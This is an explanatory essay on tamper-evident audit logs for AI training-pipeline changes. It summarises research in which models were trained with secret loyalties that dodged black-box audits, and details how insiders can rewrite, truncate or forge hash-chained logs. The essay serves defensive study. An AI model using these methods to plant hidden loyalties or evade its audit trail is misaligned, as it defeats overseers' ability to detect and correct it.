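# Tamper-Evident Audit Logs of Changes to AI Training Pipelines

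## What a log of training-pipeline changes records and is meant to catch

An audit log is a time-ordered record of actions. Each entry lists who acted, what they did, to what, and when. A training pipeline consists of the datasets, configuration files, code and compute jobs that produce an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An audit log of a training pipeline records changes to these components. It is tamper-evident if a check can reveal that someone later altered or removed an entry.

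Such a log is meant mainly to detect tampering by insiders, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the pipeline, including engineers and the managers and administrators above them. An insider who changes what a model learns can plant behaviour that tests of the finished model may well miss. With the log, investigators can also examine how the model was made.

### Post-training and the changes an insider can make

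Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text using an enormous collection of documents, many of them from the public web. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a product. This stage usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The next step uses preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. The labels come from human raters or from another AI model that follows a written set of principles. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score from a scoring model or an automatic check.

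All of these steps read data from storage, follow settings in a configuration file and run as jobs on a computing cluster. An insider can interfere at each point. Editing the data gives the model new material to train on. Changing the configuration alters how training uses the material, such as how often each dataset appears. Launching a job produces new weights from the data and settings.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) compare pre-training and post-training as targets. Outsiders can poison pre-training data by planting text on public sites, but they cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. With that access, the attacker can also study the filters and write records that pass them. User feedback is an exception,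 since outsiders can click "thumbs up" on the answers they want to encourage. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, though less likely than nation-states. They worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access as a business need.

In an earlier essay, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee examines post-training step by step. Poisoning the fine-tuning data seems feasible to him, while corrupting the human raters seems too laborious and too likely to leave a paper trail. He thinks the main difficulty is getting the company to use a privately altered model. An insider who edits the shared pipeline avoids much of that difficulty, because the altered data go into training a model the company already meant to deploy.

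### Secret loyalties and the limits of testing the model

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Joe Kwon, Alfie Lamerton and colleagues, calls that actor the principal, who might be a state, a company or an executive. The maker of an ordinary backdoor fixes the trigger and the response in advance, such as a password that makes the model write insecure code. Secret loyalties can be much less specific. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, describes a range. A model with the narrowest kind does one set thing when it receives a specific signal, while a model with the broadest kind would look for ways to help the principal in every conversation and choose how to do it. Whether current methods can produce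 the broad kind is an open question.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a narrow secret loyalty into three publicly downloadable Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models learned to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would serve that politician if acted on. The training file held about 60,000 synthetic conversations, including counter-examples in which the model refuses because the politician is the wrong one or the user is not an extremist. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the new test conversations meant to trigger it. It also appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations with non-extremist users and at most 1% of those about other politicians, where it was not supposed to.

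Lamerton and Roger then audited the models "black-box", by prompting them without inspecting their weights. They used five techniques, from asking outright to writing the opening of the model's answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. Detection was 0% for every technique and model when the auditor did not know the principal, even if the auditor knew what activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the highest detection rate for any combination of technique and model was 17% of 30 attempts. An automated auditing agent could not reliably tell the trained models from unmodified ones unless it had both the name and the activation condition.

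This evidence is limited because the samples were small and methods that inspect the weights might do better. The loyalty was also fragile. Even with full information, the auditing agent triggered it in only 40 to 50% of runs on the three main models, so some of the audits' failure may reflect a behaviour that rarely fires outside its training conditions. *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes an unreviewed test by a participant in a July 2026 hackathon. Direct questions again revealed nothing, but the participant reported visible bias after swapping entity names in otherwise identical scenarios. Black-box testing may therefore still be useful, but it seems a poor thing to rely on when nobody knows whom the model might serve.

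Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random records from each of several data mixes. Where poison made up 12.5% of the mix, 5 of the 7 records with the top concern rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of 5 were, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3. These counts are tiny, and they measure how often a top rating was correct, not how much of the poison the monitor found. A sample of 100 from the 12.5% mix should contain about a dozen poisoned records, so more than half probably escaped the top rating. But one correct top rating is enough to start an investigation, and the investigators will want to know who added the record.

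### Three changes in one night

In an invented example, an engineer adds 200 records at 02:10 to a preference dataset that already holds 40,000. A few minutes later, the engineer raises the new batch's sampling weight, which sets how often training draws on it, from 1 to 20 and launches a training job. The higher weight increases the new records' share of what the model sees from about 0.5% to about 9%.

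Two hundred records would probably not be enough to install a loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's, which took the full training file, but they might be enough for something cruder. In the same set-up, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase started working somewhere between 640 and 832 training samples. Banerjee and Aarne cite a finding that 250 malicious documents in pre-training could backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites one in which 32 fine-tuning examples compromised a classifier that screens for harmful content.

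Existing security standards already list most of what the log entries should hold. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces a control from NIST, the US standards institute, under which an audit record must establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of the people and objects involved. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, which covers a related NIST document, includes an earlier requirement that organisations be able to trace actions to individual users. A pipeline log also needs hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does, and that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different data. Here are the three entries, with hashes cut to four characters:

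| Field | Data edit | Configuration change | Job launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Engineer 17 | Engineer 17 | Engineer 17 |
| Credential used | Personal access key | Personal access key | Shared launcher account, from Engineer 17's session |
| Time | 02:10 | 02:14 | 02:19 |
| Source | Engineer 17's laptop | Engineer 17's laptop | Cluster login machine |
| Action | Add 200 records | Sampling weight 1 → 20 | Start post-training run |
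| Object | Preference dataset | Data-mix settings file | Job 8812 |
| Hash before | 9c41 | 52be | None (new job) |
| Hash after | e07a | b81d | 3f60, for a job file that lists data e07a and settings b81d |
| Approval reference | None | None | Request 2291, which covers data 9c41 and settings 52be |
| Outcome | Succeeded | Succeeded | Running |

The job launch is the most instructive entry because its approval is valid but covers data 9c41, while the job is running on data e07a. A simple program can detect this mismatch without analyzing the 200 records. The separate lines for actor and credential also matter because the whole team shares the launcher account, so the account alone wouldn't identify who launched the job.

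A reviewer can also use the log's data entry to find all 200 new records. A random sample of 100 records from the enlarged dataset would have only about a 39% chance of including even one of them.

The entries above record what went into a training run, but not what the model learned from it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a much fuller log, which would store items such as the weights, the data batch and the random seeds at every step of training, and conclude that it would probably need far too much storage.

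### Preventive and detective controls

A preventive control, such as mandatory approval by a second person, stops an unauthorised change before it takes effect, while a detective control, such as a log that somebody reviews, reveals the change during or after the event. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office, emphasises prevention. That seems right for pipelines as well. If the storage system had refused any edit without an approval, the 02:10 edit would have failed and there would be nothing to investigate.

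Approval can fail, however, and what the log adds depends on how it fails.

- **Somebody bypasses it.** An administrator may have direct write access to the storage, or the approval rule may cover job launches and leave out data edits, as in the example. The log then holds an entry with an empty approval field, and an automatic alert on empty fields costs little.
- **The approver is in on it**, or does what a manager demands. Every field is now in order, so no simple alert will fire. The log still ties a second name to the change and keeps the timing. If the approver accepted 200 preference records forty seconds after the request, at two in the morning, a reviewer has a reason to ask questions. This is much weaker evidence than an empty field.
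- **An emergency skips review.** Organisations often let engineers act first when a live product is failing. The log gives reviewers a list of those exceptions to go through the next day, and without one the emergency route is simply a way around the rule.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people be required to authorise any modification to training data. They also recommend that the developer record every transformation of the data, so that investigators can later work out where poisoned data entered.

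The log cannot undo the change. If a reviewer reads the entries at nine in the morning, job 8812 has already been running for almost seven hours. The developer can stop the job and return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, using the hashes to help identify one that predates the edit. The change is much harder to fix after the model is released. Deleting the 200 records does not remove what the model learned from them, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger as an open problem. The log also cannot reverse anything the model has already done for its users.

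### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

AI policy writers often ask for "tamper-proof" logs. Banerjee and Aarne use the term for logging in general and for the record of changes to data filters, and *Secretly Loyal AIs* also recommends tamper-proof logging systems. The term literally means that nobody can alter or delete an entry. Few systems can stop an administrator who controls the machines that store the log from doing either.

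*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents with high-level access, cites a definition of "tamper-evident" under which later modification, deletion or gaps in the record are detectable. An insider can still wreck such a log, but a proper check will reveal the damage. The check may not recover a missing entry or identify who removed it.

Preventing tampering and detecting it require a developer to build different things. Banerjee and Aarne's storage measures for training data include write-once drives, which prevent overwriting, and periodic re-hashing, which only reveals that something has changed. Re-hashing works only if someone runs it and compares the result with a hash that the insider could not replace. A buyer or regulator who reads "tamper-proof" in a document can't tell which kind of measure the developer means.

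### Four conditions for catching the engineer

The log exposes the engineer only if the system captured the act, the entry survived, somebody read it, and that reader recognised the problem.

A log misses changes made by a route that the logger does not cover. For example, an insider might train a poisoned model elsewhere and copy its weights over the legitimate file, and a log of data edits, settings and jobs would show nothing unusual. To address this, Banerjee and Aarne propose signing checkpoints and verifying them at each stage of development. Timing also matters, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites guidance that systems should record each event when it happens rather than reconstruct the record at the end of a workflow.

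Whether log entries survive depends on who can rewrite or purge the log and how long the developer keeps it. Cryptographic methods can reveal that an entry was rewritten, but they can't recover one that a routine deletion schedule has removed. In the fictional attack that opens *AI Integrity*, the developer discovers that its coding model was compromised nine months after the damage begins. By then, a log with a 90-day limit would have lost every relevant entry.

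Somebody also has to read the entries, and on a busy cluster three lines from 02:10 are easy to miss among many routine ones. Software can check for an empty approval field or mismatched hashes, but a person or an AI monitor has to judge whether 200 preference records are harmless, which takes time.

Recognition may be the hardest of the four. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argues that even auditors with the full training logs could not detect subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's harmless-looking output. If the 200 records contain data like this, a reviewer who opens them will find nothing wrong. The reviewer can still notice the missing approval, which is reason enough to stop the job. But if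 a colluding approver has filled in that field as well, very little in the log will look suspicious.

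## How a log can reveal that a past entry was altered

Cryptography helps mainly with one of the four conditions for catching the engineer, the survival of the entry. The basic method makes each entry depend on the ones before it, so altering an entry later leaves evidence elsewhere in the log. Whether anyone can detect that evidence depends on who holds the keys and whether someone kept an old hash, and the simplest construction provides less protection than it appears to.

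### A hash chain with six entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's own text and the hash of the entry before it:

`h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i-1))`

H is a public hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is a fixed starting value that need not be secret. *QCIVET* (2026), a framework for checking pipelines that mix quantum and ordinary computing, uses this form. The table shows such a chain, with three harmless entries from the evening before followed by the three night-time changes. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

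| No. | Time | Entry | Original hash | Hash after a rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17:40 | Engineer 17 files Request 2291 for data 9c41 and settings 52be | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 17:55 | Engineer 23 approves Request 2291 | 77c0 | 77c0 |
| 3 | 22:00 | Backup service copies data 9c41 | 1be9 | 1be9 |
| 4 | 02:10 | Engineer 17 adds 200 records, giving data e07a | d52a | 6e13 |
| 5 | 02:14 | Engineer 17 raises the sampling weight, giving settings b81d | 0c8e | b2f8 |
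| 6 | 02:19 | Engineer 17 starts job 8812 | 94b7 | 41da |

Suppose that an insider with write access to the log changes the actor in entry 4 to Engineer 31 so that the inquiry starts with somebody else. A verification program replays the chain by starting from h_0, recomputing every hash and comparing each result with the stored one. For entry 4 it gets 6e13, but the file holds d52a, so it reports a mismatch. To avoid this without changing the stored hashes, the insider would need a false entry that also hashes to d52a. Finding one would take about 65,000 tries with a four-character hash. A full SHA-256 hash has 64 characters, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a false entry that matches it.

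But the insider can also overwrite the hashes, because nothing in the formula is secret. The insider replaces d52a with 6e13, computes a new h_5 from the unchanged text of entry 5 and the new h_4, and does the same for h_6. Every stored hash now matches its recomputed value, so a replay finds nothing wrong. Recomputing three entries takes a computer no noticeable time, and ten million would take minutes at most.

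Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the insider deletes entries 4 to 6, the log ends at 22:00 with hash 1be9, and the remaining three entries form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening the genome designs of AI agents, points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks the same as one that never had more entries. A reviewer could notice that job 8812 is running without a log entry, but only by looking at the cluster.

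An unkeyed chain that stands alone therefore detects only careless tampering. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a ledger for AI-assisted data work, claims that one append-only file and a verification routine are enough for a reviewer to detect tampering. This is true only if something else keeps the file append-only, so that an insider cannot rewrite it. The same weakness affects some software for logging model development, such as the prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), whose unkeyed chain starts from the fixed word "GENESIS". *BioFirewall* acknowledges that its own chain catches accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges but misses a rewrite by whoever controls both the log and the verifier.

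The reviewer can detect both changes if they noted the hash 94b7 at 02:20 and kept it where the insider cannot reach it. The rewritten chain ends in 41da and the shortened one in 1be9, so neither matches. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, states this guarantee as a game. The adversary receives the whole log, may alter, delete, insert, reorder or truncate entries, and wins if the result still verifies against the same outside copy of the last hash. The adversary's chance of winning should be negligible if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and the encoding is unambiguous. The encoding is easy to get wrong. If the logger runs its fields together, "actor 17, 200 records" and "actor 1, 7200 records" both become 17200, and the insider can swap one for the other without changing any hash.

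### Adding a secret key

An outside copy is one remedy for the recomputation attack, and a secret is another. The logger can use a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a short tag that only somebody with the right key can compute. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work in long loops, builds its chain this way, with the entry's number included in every tag:

`h_i = MAC(key, i, entry_i, h_(i-1))`

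An insider who can write to the storage but lacks the key can no longer recompute hashes 4 to 6. Detecting truncation requires a further measure, because the tags on the first three entries remain valid after the later entries are deleted. *Safety Does Not Compose* uses checkpoints that record the log's length at intervals, but entries written after the latest checkpoint can still be deleted without detection.

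The key is the weak point. The logging machine needs it for every new entry, so it keeps the key in memory, where an administrator can probably read it. If the key never changes, anyone who takes over the machine today can forge any entry, back to the first.

### Forward integrity

Forward integrity removes this danger for entries written before the takeover. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with the first definition, which appeared in a 1997 technical report. A fuller paper, Bellare and Yee (2001), applies keys that change over time to access logs on machines that may be broken into. The best-known design is from Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, with a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

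Their set-up has an untrusted machine, which keeps the log, and a trusted machine somewhere else. The two share a first key. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the logger does this for entry number j:

```
h_j       = H(h_(j-1), entry_j)
tag_j     = MAC(key_j, h_j)
key_(j+1) = H(key_j)        then erase key_j
```

Anyone who has key 4 can hash it to get key 5, but nobody can feasibly work back from key 5 to key 4. The trusted machine still has key 1, so it can compute any later key by repeated hashing and check any tag.

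Suppose the engineer seizes the logging machine at 02:25, after entry 6. The machine holds only key 7. The engineer can change the name in entry 4 and recompute the hashes, but cannot make a valid tag for the new h_4 because key 4 no longer exists on the machine, so the tag fails when the trusted machine checks it. The engineer can also delete entries, but cannot forge replacements. But if the takeover happens after the logger writes an entry and before it replaces the key, the engineer can forge that one entry.

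Schneier and Kelsey state that this protection does not cover entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, since the attacker then controls what it writes. They add that an erasure can be detected only if the machine eventually communicates with the trusted one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, adopts this threat boundary unchanged.

Schneier and Kelsey also noted that the problem disappears if a fast, reliable link always connects the two machines, because the logger can then send every entry away at once. They had in mind electronic wallets and similar devices, which are often offline. Training clusters usually have good networks, so a developer would do better to send each entry immediately to a machine under separate administration. Evolving keys are then still useful for protecting entries queued while the link is down, though this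 is a narrower use than Schneier and Kelsey intended.

### The first key and the honest machine

Forward integrity fails if the insider has the first key. Anyone with that key can derive all the later ones, rewrite the log from the beginning and give every entry a valid tag. At an AI developer, this person may be the administrator who installed the logging service or the one who runs the trusted machine. If one administrator runs both machines, the scheme provides very little protection against that person.

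The protection also fails if the insider controlled the logging machine from the start. It relies on the machine erasing its old keys, but a machine with altered software can secretly keep them. Such a machine can also write false entries in the first place. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a mailing-list message in which John Kelsey warns that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

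Public-key signatures solve part of the first-key problem. With MACs, any auditor who has the key to check tags can also forge them. In *Logcrypt*, Holt and Seamons (2005) instead had the logger sign with an evolving private key. Anyone can verify the signatures using public information, which isn't enough to forge them. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes* (2012) describes a scheme in which a verifier stores one small public key, regardless of the number of entries and logging machines. Signatures don't protect against a dishonest logger, though, because it holds the signing key.

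### Attacks on the early schemes

The early designs had flaws even when the log was started honestly. Ma and Tsudik described two flaws in the Schneier-Kelsey scheme and found the same ones in Bellare and Yee's.

In the truncation attack, the engineer deletes the newest entries together with their tags. The remaining entries are still valid, so the trusted machine can't detect the deletion unless it knows how many entries to expect. The engineer can't add valid entries after the cut, because the next one would need key 4, which the engineer doesn't have. But if the log just ends there, it may look as if there was nothing more to record.

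The other attack, delayed detection, works when a reviewer wants to read the log before the trusted machine has a full copy. The reviewer replays the chain and asks the trusted machine to confirm only the last tag, relying on the last hash to cover everything before it. The engineer who seized the machine at 02:25 can change entry 4, recompute hashes 4 to 6, leave the old tags in place and then write an entry 7 with a valid tag from key 7. The chain still replays and the last tag is correct, so the reviewer accepts a log with Engineer 31's name in it. The change is detected only when the trusted machine checks every tag and finds that the old tag on entry 4 no longer matches.

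Ma and Tsudik address truncation by folding each new tag into a single running tag and erasing the separate ones. The engineer then finds one value that covers entries 1 to 6, and cannot extract from it a value that covers only 1 to 3. A reviewer who wants to check one entry must therefore verify all of them, unless the logger uses an extended version that safely keeps the individual signatures. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, a system that instead addresses truncation by encrypting the tags.

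The cryptography also can't reveal changes made to a message before it is sealed. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, describes a 2020 attack by Paccagnella and colleagues on secure logging systems for Linux. Linux puts each log message in a queue, and a separate program seals it a little later. An attacker can flood the queue to lengthen the delay, gain administrator rights and edit the messages before the program reaches them. According to Hoang and colleagues, this broke every existing system except the one that Paccagnella's group built in response, which seals messages before they enter the queue. QuickLog2, which Hoang's group built, also seals messages before they enter the queue. It uses a single running tag and takes about 205 nanoseconds for a 256-byte message.

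A log of pipeline changes handles far fewer events than an operating system's log, so it doesn't need that speed. It should still follow the same order, sealing each entry before the change is applied. If the storage service applies the 02:10 edit first and seals the entry minutes later, an insider could alter the entry in between.

### The Merkle history tree

Forward integrity assumes that the logger was honest until some moment. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops this assumption. Its logger may be hostile from the beginning, and the programs that submit entries may later collude with it. Whenever the logger adds an entry, it signs a new log head, which is a hash that commits to the whole log at that moment. Auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible, keep old log heads and regularly make the logger prove that it has not changed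 earlier entries.

A hash chain can serve here too, since its last hash is a log head. The trouble is the cost of checking. To connect an old entry to today's head, an auditor needs every entry or hash in between. Crosby and Wallach use a Merkle tree, in which the logger hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. Below is such a tree for the running example after two more entries, a saved checkpoint (7) and a routine test (8):

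```
                         head 8
                    /              \
             h(1-4)                  h(5-8)
            /      \                /      \
       h(1-2)      h(3-4)      h(5-6)      h(7-8)
       /    \      /    \      /    \      /    \
      h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
```

Here h4 is the hash of entry 4 alone, and h(3-4) is the hash of h3 and h4 together. If somebody changes entry 4, then h4, h(3-4), h(1-4) and the head all change. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, shows the same series of changes with four records. Crosby and Wallach also put a 0 in front of the data when they hash an entry and a 1 when they hash a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

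**An inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log (Crosby and Wallach call it a membership proof). The reviewer has the text of entry 4 and trusts head 8. The operator sends three hashes: h3, h(1-2) and h(5-8). The reviewer then

1. hashes entry 4 to get h4,
2. hashes h3 with h4 to get h(3-4),
3. hashes h(1-2) with h(3-4) to get h(1-4),
4. hashes h(1-4) with h(5-8) and compares the result with head 8.

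If the operator hands over a version of entry 4 with Engineer 31's name, the first hash in the calculation will be wrong, and so will every hash computed from it. To hide the change, the operator would have to find other hashes that produce the same head, which is as hard as finding two inputs with the same hash.

**A consistency proof** shows that the log has only grown since an earlier head. Suppose the reviewer kept the head from 02:20, when the log had six entries and the head was the hash of h(1-4) and h(5-6). The operator sends h(1-4), h(5-6) and h(7-8). The reviewer recomputes the old head from the first two, then recomputes head 8 from all three by hashing h(5-6) with h(7-8) and then h(1-4) with the result. If both match, the reviewer knows that entries 1 to 6 are the same in both logs without reading them. If the operator rewrote entry 4 between the two heads, no value of h(1-4)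 fits both. Crosby and Wallach fill the empty places in an unfinished tree with a marker, so the calculation differs slightly, but the same argument applies.

The proofs stay small because each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof and doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A tree with 23 levels above the entries holds about 8.4 million entries, and one with 24 holds about 16.8 million, so a log of ten million needs 24 levels. An inclusion proof then takes at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes. In a hash chain of the same length, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would average five million hashes, or 160 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach's proofs also include the path to a second entry, so they need up to two hashes per level, or at most 48 hashes (1,536 bytes) for ten million entries.

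The tree alone does not stop the recomputation attack. An insider who controls the log can rebuild it from a false entry 4 as easily as a chain, and the new tree will be internally consistent. The rewrite fails only if an auditor has an old head and asks for a proof. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat auditing as part of the definition of a tamper-evident log, because a log operator who knows that nobody will check a particular head can alter the entries that head was supposed to fix. They want the submitting program to pass each head to auditors immediately, before anyone can use the program in a rewrite. In a training pipeline, the storage service could forward the 02:10 head to a team outside the log administrators' control.

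They also suggest that auditors could check a random selection of heads, since a logger that tampers regularly would almost certainly be caught. This offers less protection against an insider like the engineer, who needs to hide only one night's work. If auditors check one head in ten, a single alteration that only one head could expose has a 90% chance of going undetected.

### Proving that a search left nothing out

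Reviewers rarely want to check one known entry. They are more likely to ask for every change that lacked an approval, and an operator who is protecting somebody could leave a few out. Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that reviewers can detect such omissions. The logger flags each entry that meets some condition, along with every node above it, and the hashes cover the flags too.

In the example, the data edit (entry 4) and the configuration change (entry 5) have no approval, so the logger flags them and the nodes above them. The operator's answer contains those two entries and the hashes of the branches without flags, which are h(1-2), h3, h6 and h(7-8). The reviewer can then confirm that these combine to produce the head and that no unopened branch carries a flag. The operator therefore cannot hide a flagged entry from an honest auditor, provided that the logger set the flag correctly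 when it wrote the entry. This flag would not mark the job launch, which has a valid approval for the wrong data. A developer would need a second flag for mismatched hashes, and would have to define it before creating the log, because Crosby and Wallach's log cannot change its flags once it exists.

The same device lets an operator delete old entries without destroying the evidence for the rest. The operator removes branches that contain nothing the rules require it to keep, keeps the hash at the top of each, and can prove that it deleted nothing else. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted every entry except those from a single computer. This left 1.92% of the entries, in a file 2.29% of the original size. However, the operator can no longer produce proofs for heads from a deleted stretch, so auditors have to check those heads before the deletion.

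### Speed in 2009

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on a desktop computer with a 2.4 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory. They took four million log entries from thirteen university servers and replayed them twenty times, for 80 million in all.

| Task | Speed | Average size or range |
|---|---|---|
| Add entries and sign a head for each | 1,750 per second | |
| Add entries, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 per second | |
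| Inclusion proofs for the latest 5 million entries | 8,600 per second | 2,400 bytes |
| Inclusion proofs for entries anywhere in the log | 32 per second | 3,100 bytes |
| Consistency proofs | 10,500 to 18,000 per second | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |

Signing took 83% of the processor time for new entries. The rate fell to 32 proofs per second because the system had to wait for the disk. The proofs are larger than simple arithmetic would give, partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of search flags. With a hash chain, proving that a random entry was in the same log would have taken about 800 MB.

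These figures are from 2009. The prototype used SHA-1 hashes and 1,024-bit signatures, which no new system should use, and current hardware is much faster. Even then, the cryptography was fast enough for a log of pipeline changes, since the thirteen servers together produced about ten entries per second and people who edit datasets and settings will produce fewer. The storage overhead was more significant because the tree nearly doubled the log from 14.0 GB to 27.6 GB, though a record of human edits would be tiny by comparison.

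### What a valid proof leaves open

An inclusion proof shows that a particular head commits to a given text at a given position. A consistency proof shows that the log under a later head begins with all the entries under an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach combine the two in a property they call historical consistency. If two heads pass the consistency check and the operator proves what entry 4 was under each, the two versions must be identical. This assumes a sound hash function and an old head that the insider could not replace.

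The proofs do not show that an entry was true when the logger wrote it. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage, which their tree would preserve like any other entry. The time field could also be wrong. An entry marked 02:10 could have been written at 02:40, because the hashes show only that it existed by the time somebody outside received a head that covers it.

These checks also do not show that the logger recorded every event. *AuthGuard-R* acknowledges this limit in its own security game, which assumes that a trusted component creates the records correctly. If an administrator switches logging off at 02:09 and back on at 02:20, a data edit made in between leaves no entry. The next entry links directly to the entry for the 22:00 backup, and every check succeeds. A proof can expose the removal of an entry, but no entry was ever created for this edit. Periodically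 re-hashing the dataset would still reveal the edit, because the result would not match the last data hash in the log.

The name in an entry also does not prove who made the request. Entry 4 shows only that a request arrived with Engineer 17's personal access key. The request might have come from a colleague at an unlocked laptop, malicious software, or someone who had copied the key. A digital signature made on the engineer's own device would narrow the possibilities, but it would still identify a key and not a person. The insider who wanted Engineer 31 to take the blame could have avoided rewriting the log by stealing Engineer 31's key before 02:10 and using it to make the request. Entry 4 would then have contained the wrong name from the beginning, and every proof would be valid.

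## External anchoring and the record of public certificate logs

If an insider rewrites a hash chain, the change can be detected only by comparing the chain with an older hash that the insider cannot replace. External anchoring secures such a hash in advance by storing log heads with people, or in places, outside the log operator's control.

Suppose an outside auditor received the head of the six-entry log, 0c8e, at 02:15, just after entry 5. After the insider puts Engineer 31's name in entry 4 and recomputes the chain, the hash at position 5 is b2f8, so the auditor knows somebody rewrote at least one of the first five entries.

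The insider can still change the actor on the job launch in entry 6 and recompute only the last hash. The auditor's check will pass because the first five entries are intact.

### Timestamps that a dishonest service cannot fake

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to prove when a file existed. The client sends a hash of the file to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never receives the file, so it can't read or lose it, and it doesn't need to store anything. It could still collude with the client. A developer could send the hash 0c8e to such a service at 02:15 and keep the signed reply.

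Collusion is harder to rule out. If the insider has a friend at the service, the friend can sign b2f8 and write 02:15 next to it. Haber and Stornetta's remedy is to link each certificate to the one before:

```
C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n)
L_n = (t_(n-1), id_(n-1), y_(n-1), H(L_(n-1)))
```

The certificate for request n, C_n, contains the time, the client's identity, the submitted hash y_n and a link L_n, which includes the details of the previous request and a hash of the previous link. The service also tells each client who made the next request. The friend can no longer insert b2f8 at 02:15, because the certificates issued just afterwards already contain 0c8e and belong to other clients. A sceptic can ask those clients for their copies. The only remaining fraud is to fake a chain of certificates longer than any sceptic will follow. The defence also depends on some clients keeping their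 certificates.

A log's operator can anchor it externally by printing its current hash in a newspaper. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used these time-stamping ideas since 1995. The post includes 2018 photographs of Haber with a copy of the *New York Times* in which Surety's latest hash is circled. Anyone who wanted to change that hash would have to replace the printed copies.

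Linking can also establish both an earliest and a latest time for an entry. If the developer writes the service's 02:00 certificate into its own log, every later entry's hash depends on that certificate, so nobody could have computed those hashes before 02:00. A new anchor at 03:00 then shows that the entries existed by 03:00. An entry marked 02:10 must therefore have been logged between 02:00 and 03:00.

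Haber and Stornetta's second scheme needs no central service. The submitted hash seeds a random-number generator, which picks k other clients, and all of them must sign the hash and the time. Because the hash determines the signers, a forger cannot simply choose friendly ones. If a tenth of the clients are corrupt and k is 10, a forger would need about ten billion attempts to find a hash that selects only corrupt ones.

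### How long an entry stays open to rewriting

Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company could hash each day's documents into a log and timestamp the log at the close of business. This requires only one timestamp a day, but it leaves an exposure window, the time between an event and the first external anchor that covers it. The table gives the windows for the data edit and the job launch.

| Anchoring schedule | First anchor after the edit | Window for the 02:10 edit | Window for the 02:19 launch |
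|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour, on the hour | 03:00 | 50 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Daily at 18:00 | 18:00 | 15 hours 50 minutes | 15 hours 41 minutes |
| Daily at midnight | Midnight the next night | 21 hours 50 minutes | 21 hours 41 minutes |

Within the window, an insider who controls the log can change names, delete all three night-time entries or insert a false approval dated 02:08. Entries covered by an earlier anchor are safe. With hourly or midnight anchoring, these include the 22:00 backup and everything before it, but anchoring at 18:00 leaves the backup entry open to rewriting too.

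The difference matters most when a reviewer arrives at 9 a.m. Hourly anchoring will have fixed the entries six hours earlier. Under either daily schedule, the reviewer may be reading a forgery that no outside record contradicts, and the insider can keep changing it during the day in response to the reviewer's questions.

Daily anchoring is adequate against insiders who learn only later which records they want to alter. Haber and Stornetta describe records as "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody knows, when the records are made, which ones will later be worth altering. A manager who learns after nine months that the log incriminates the company is too late to alter it undetected under any of these schedules, whereas the engineer knows at 02:10 exactly which entries to change.

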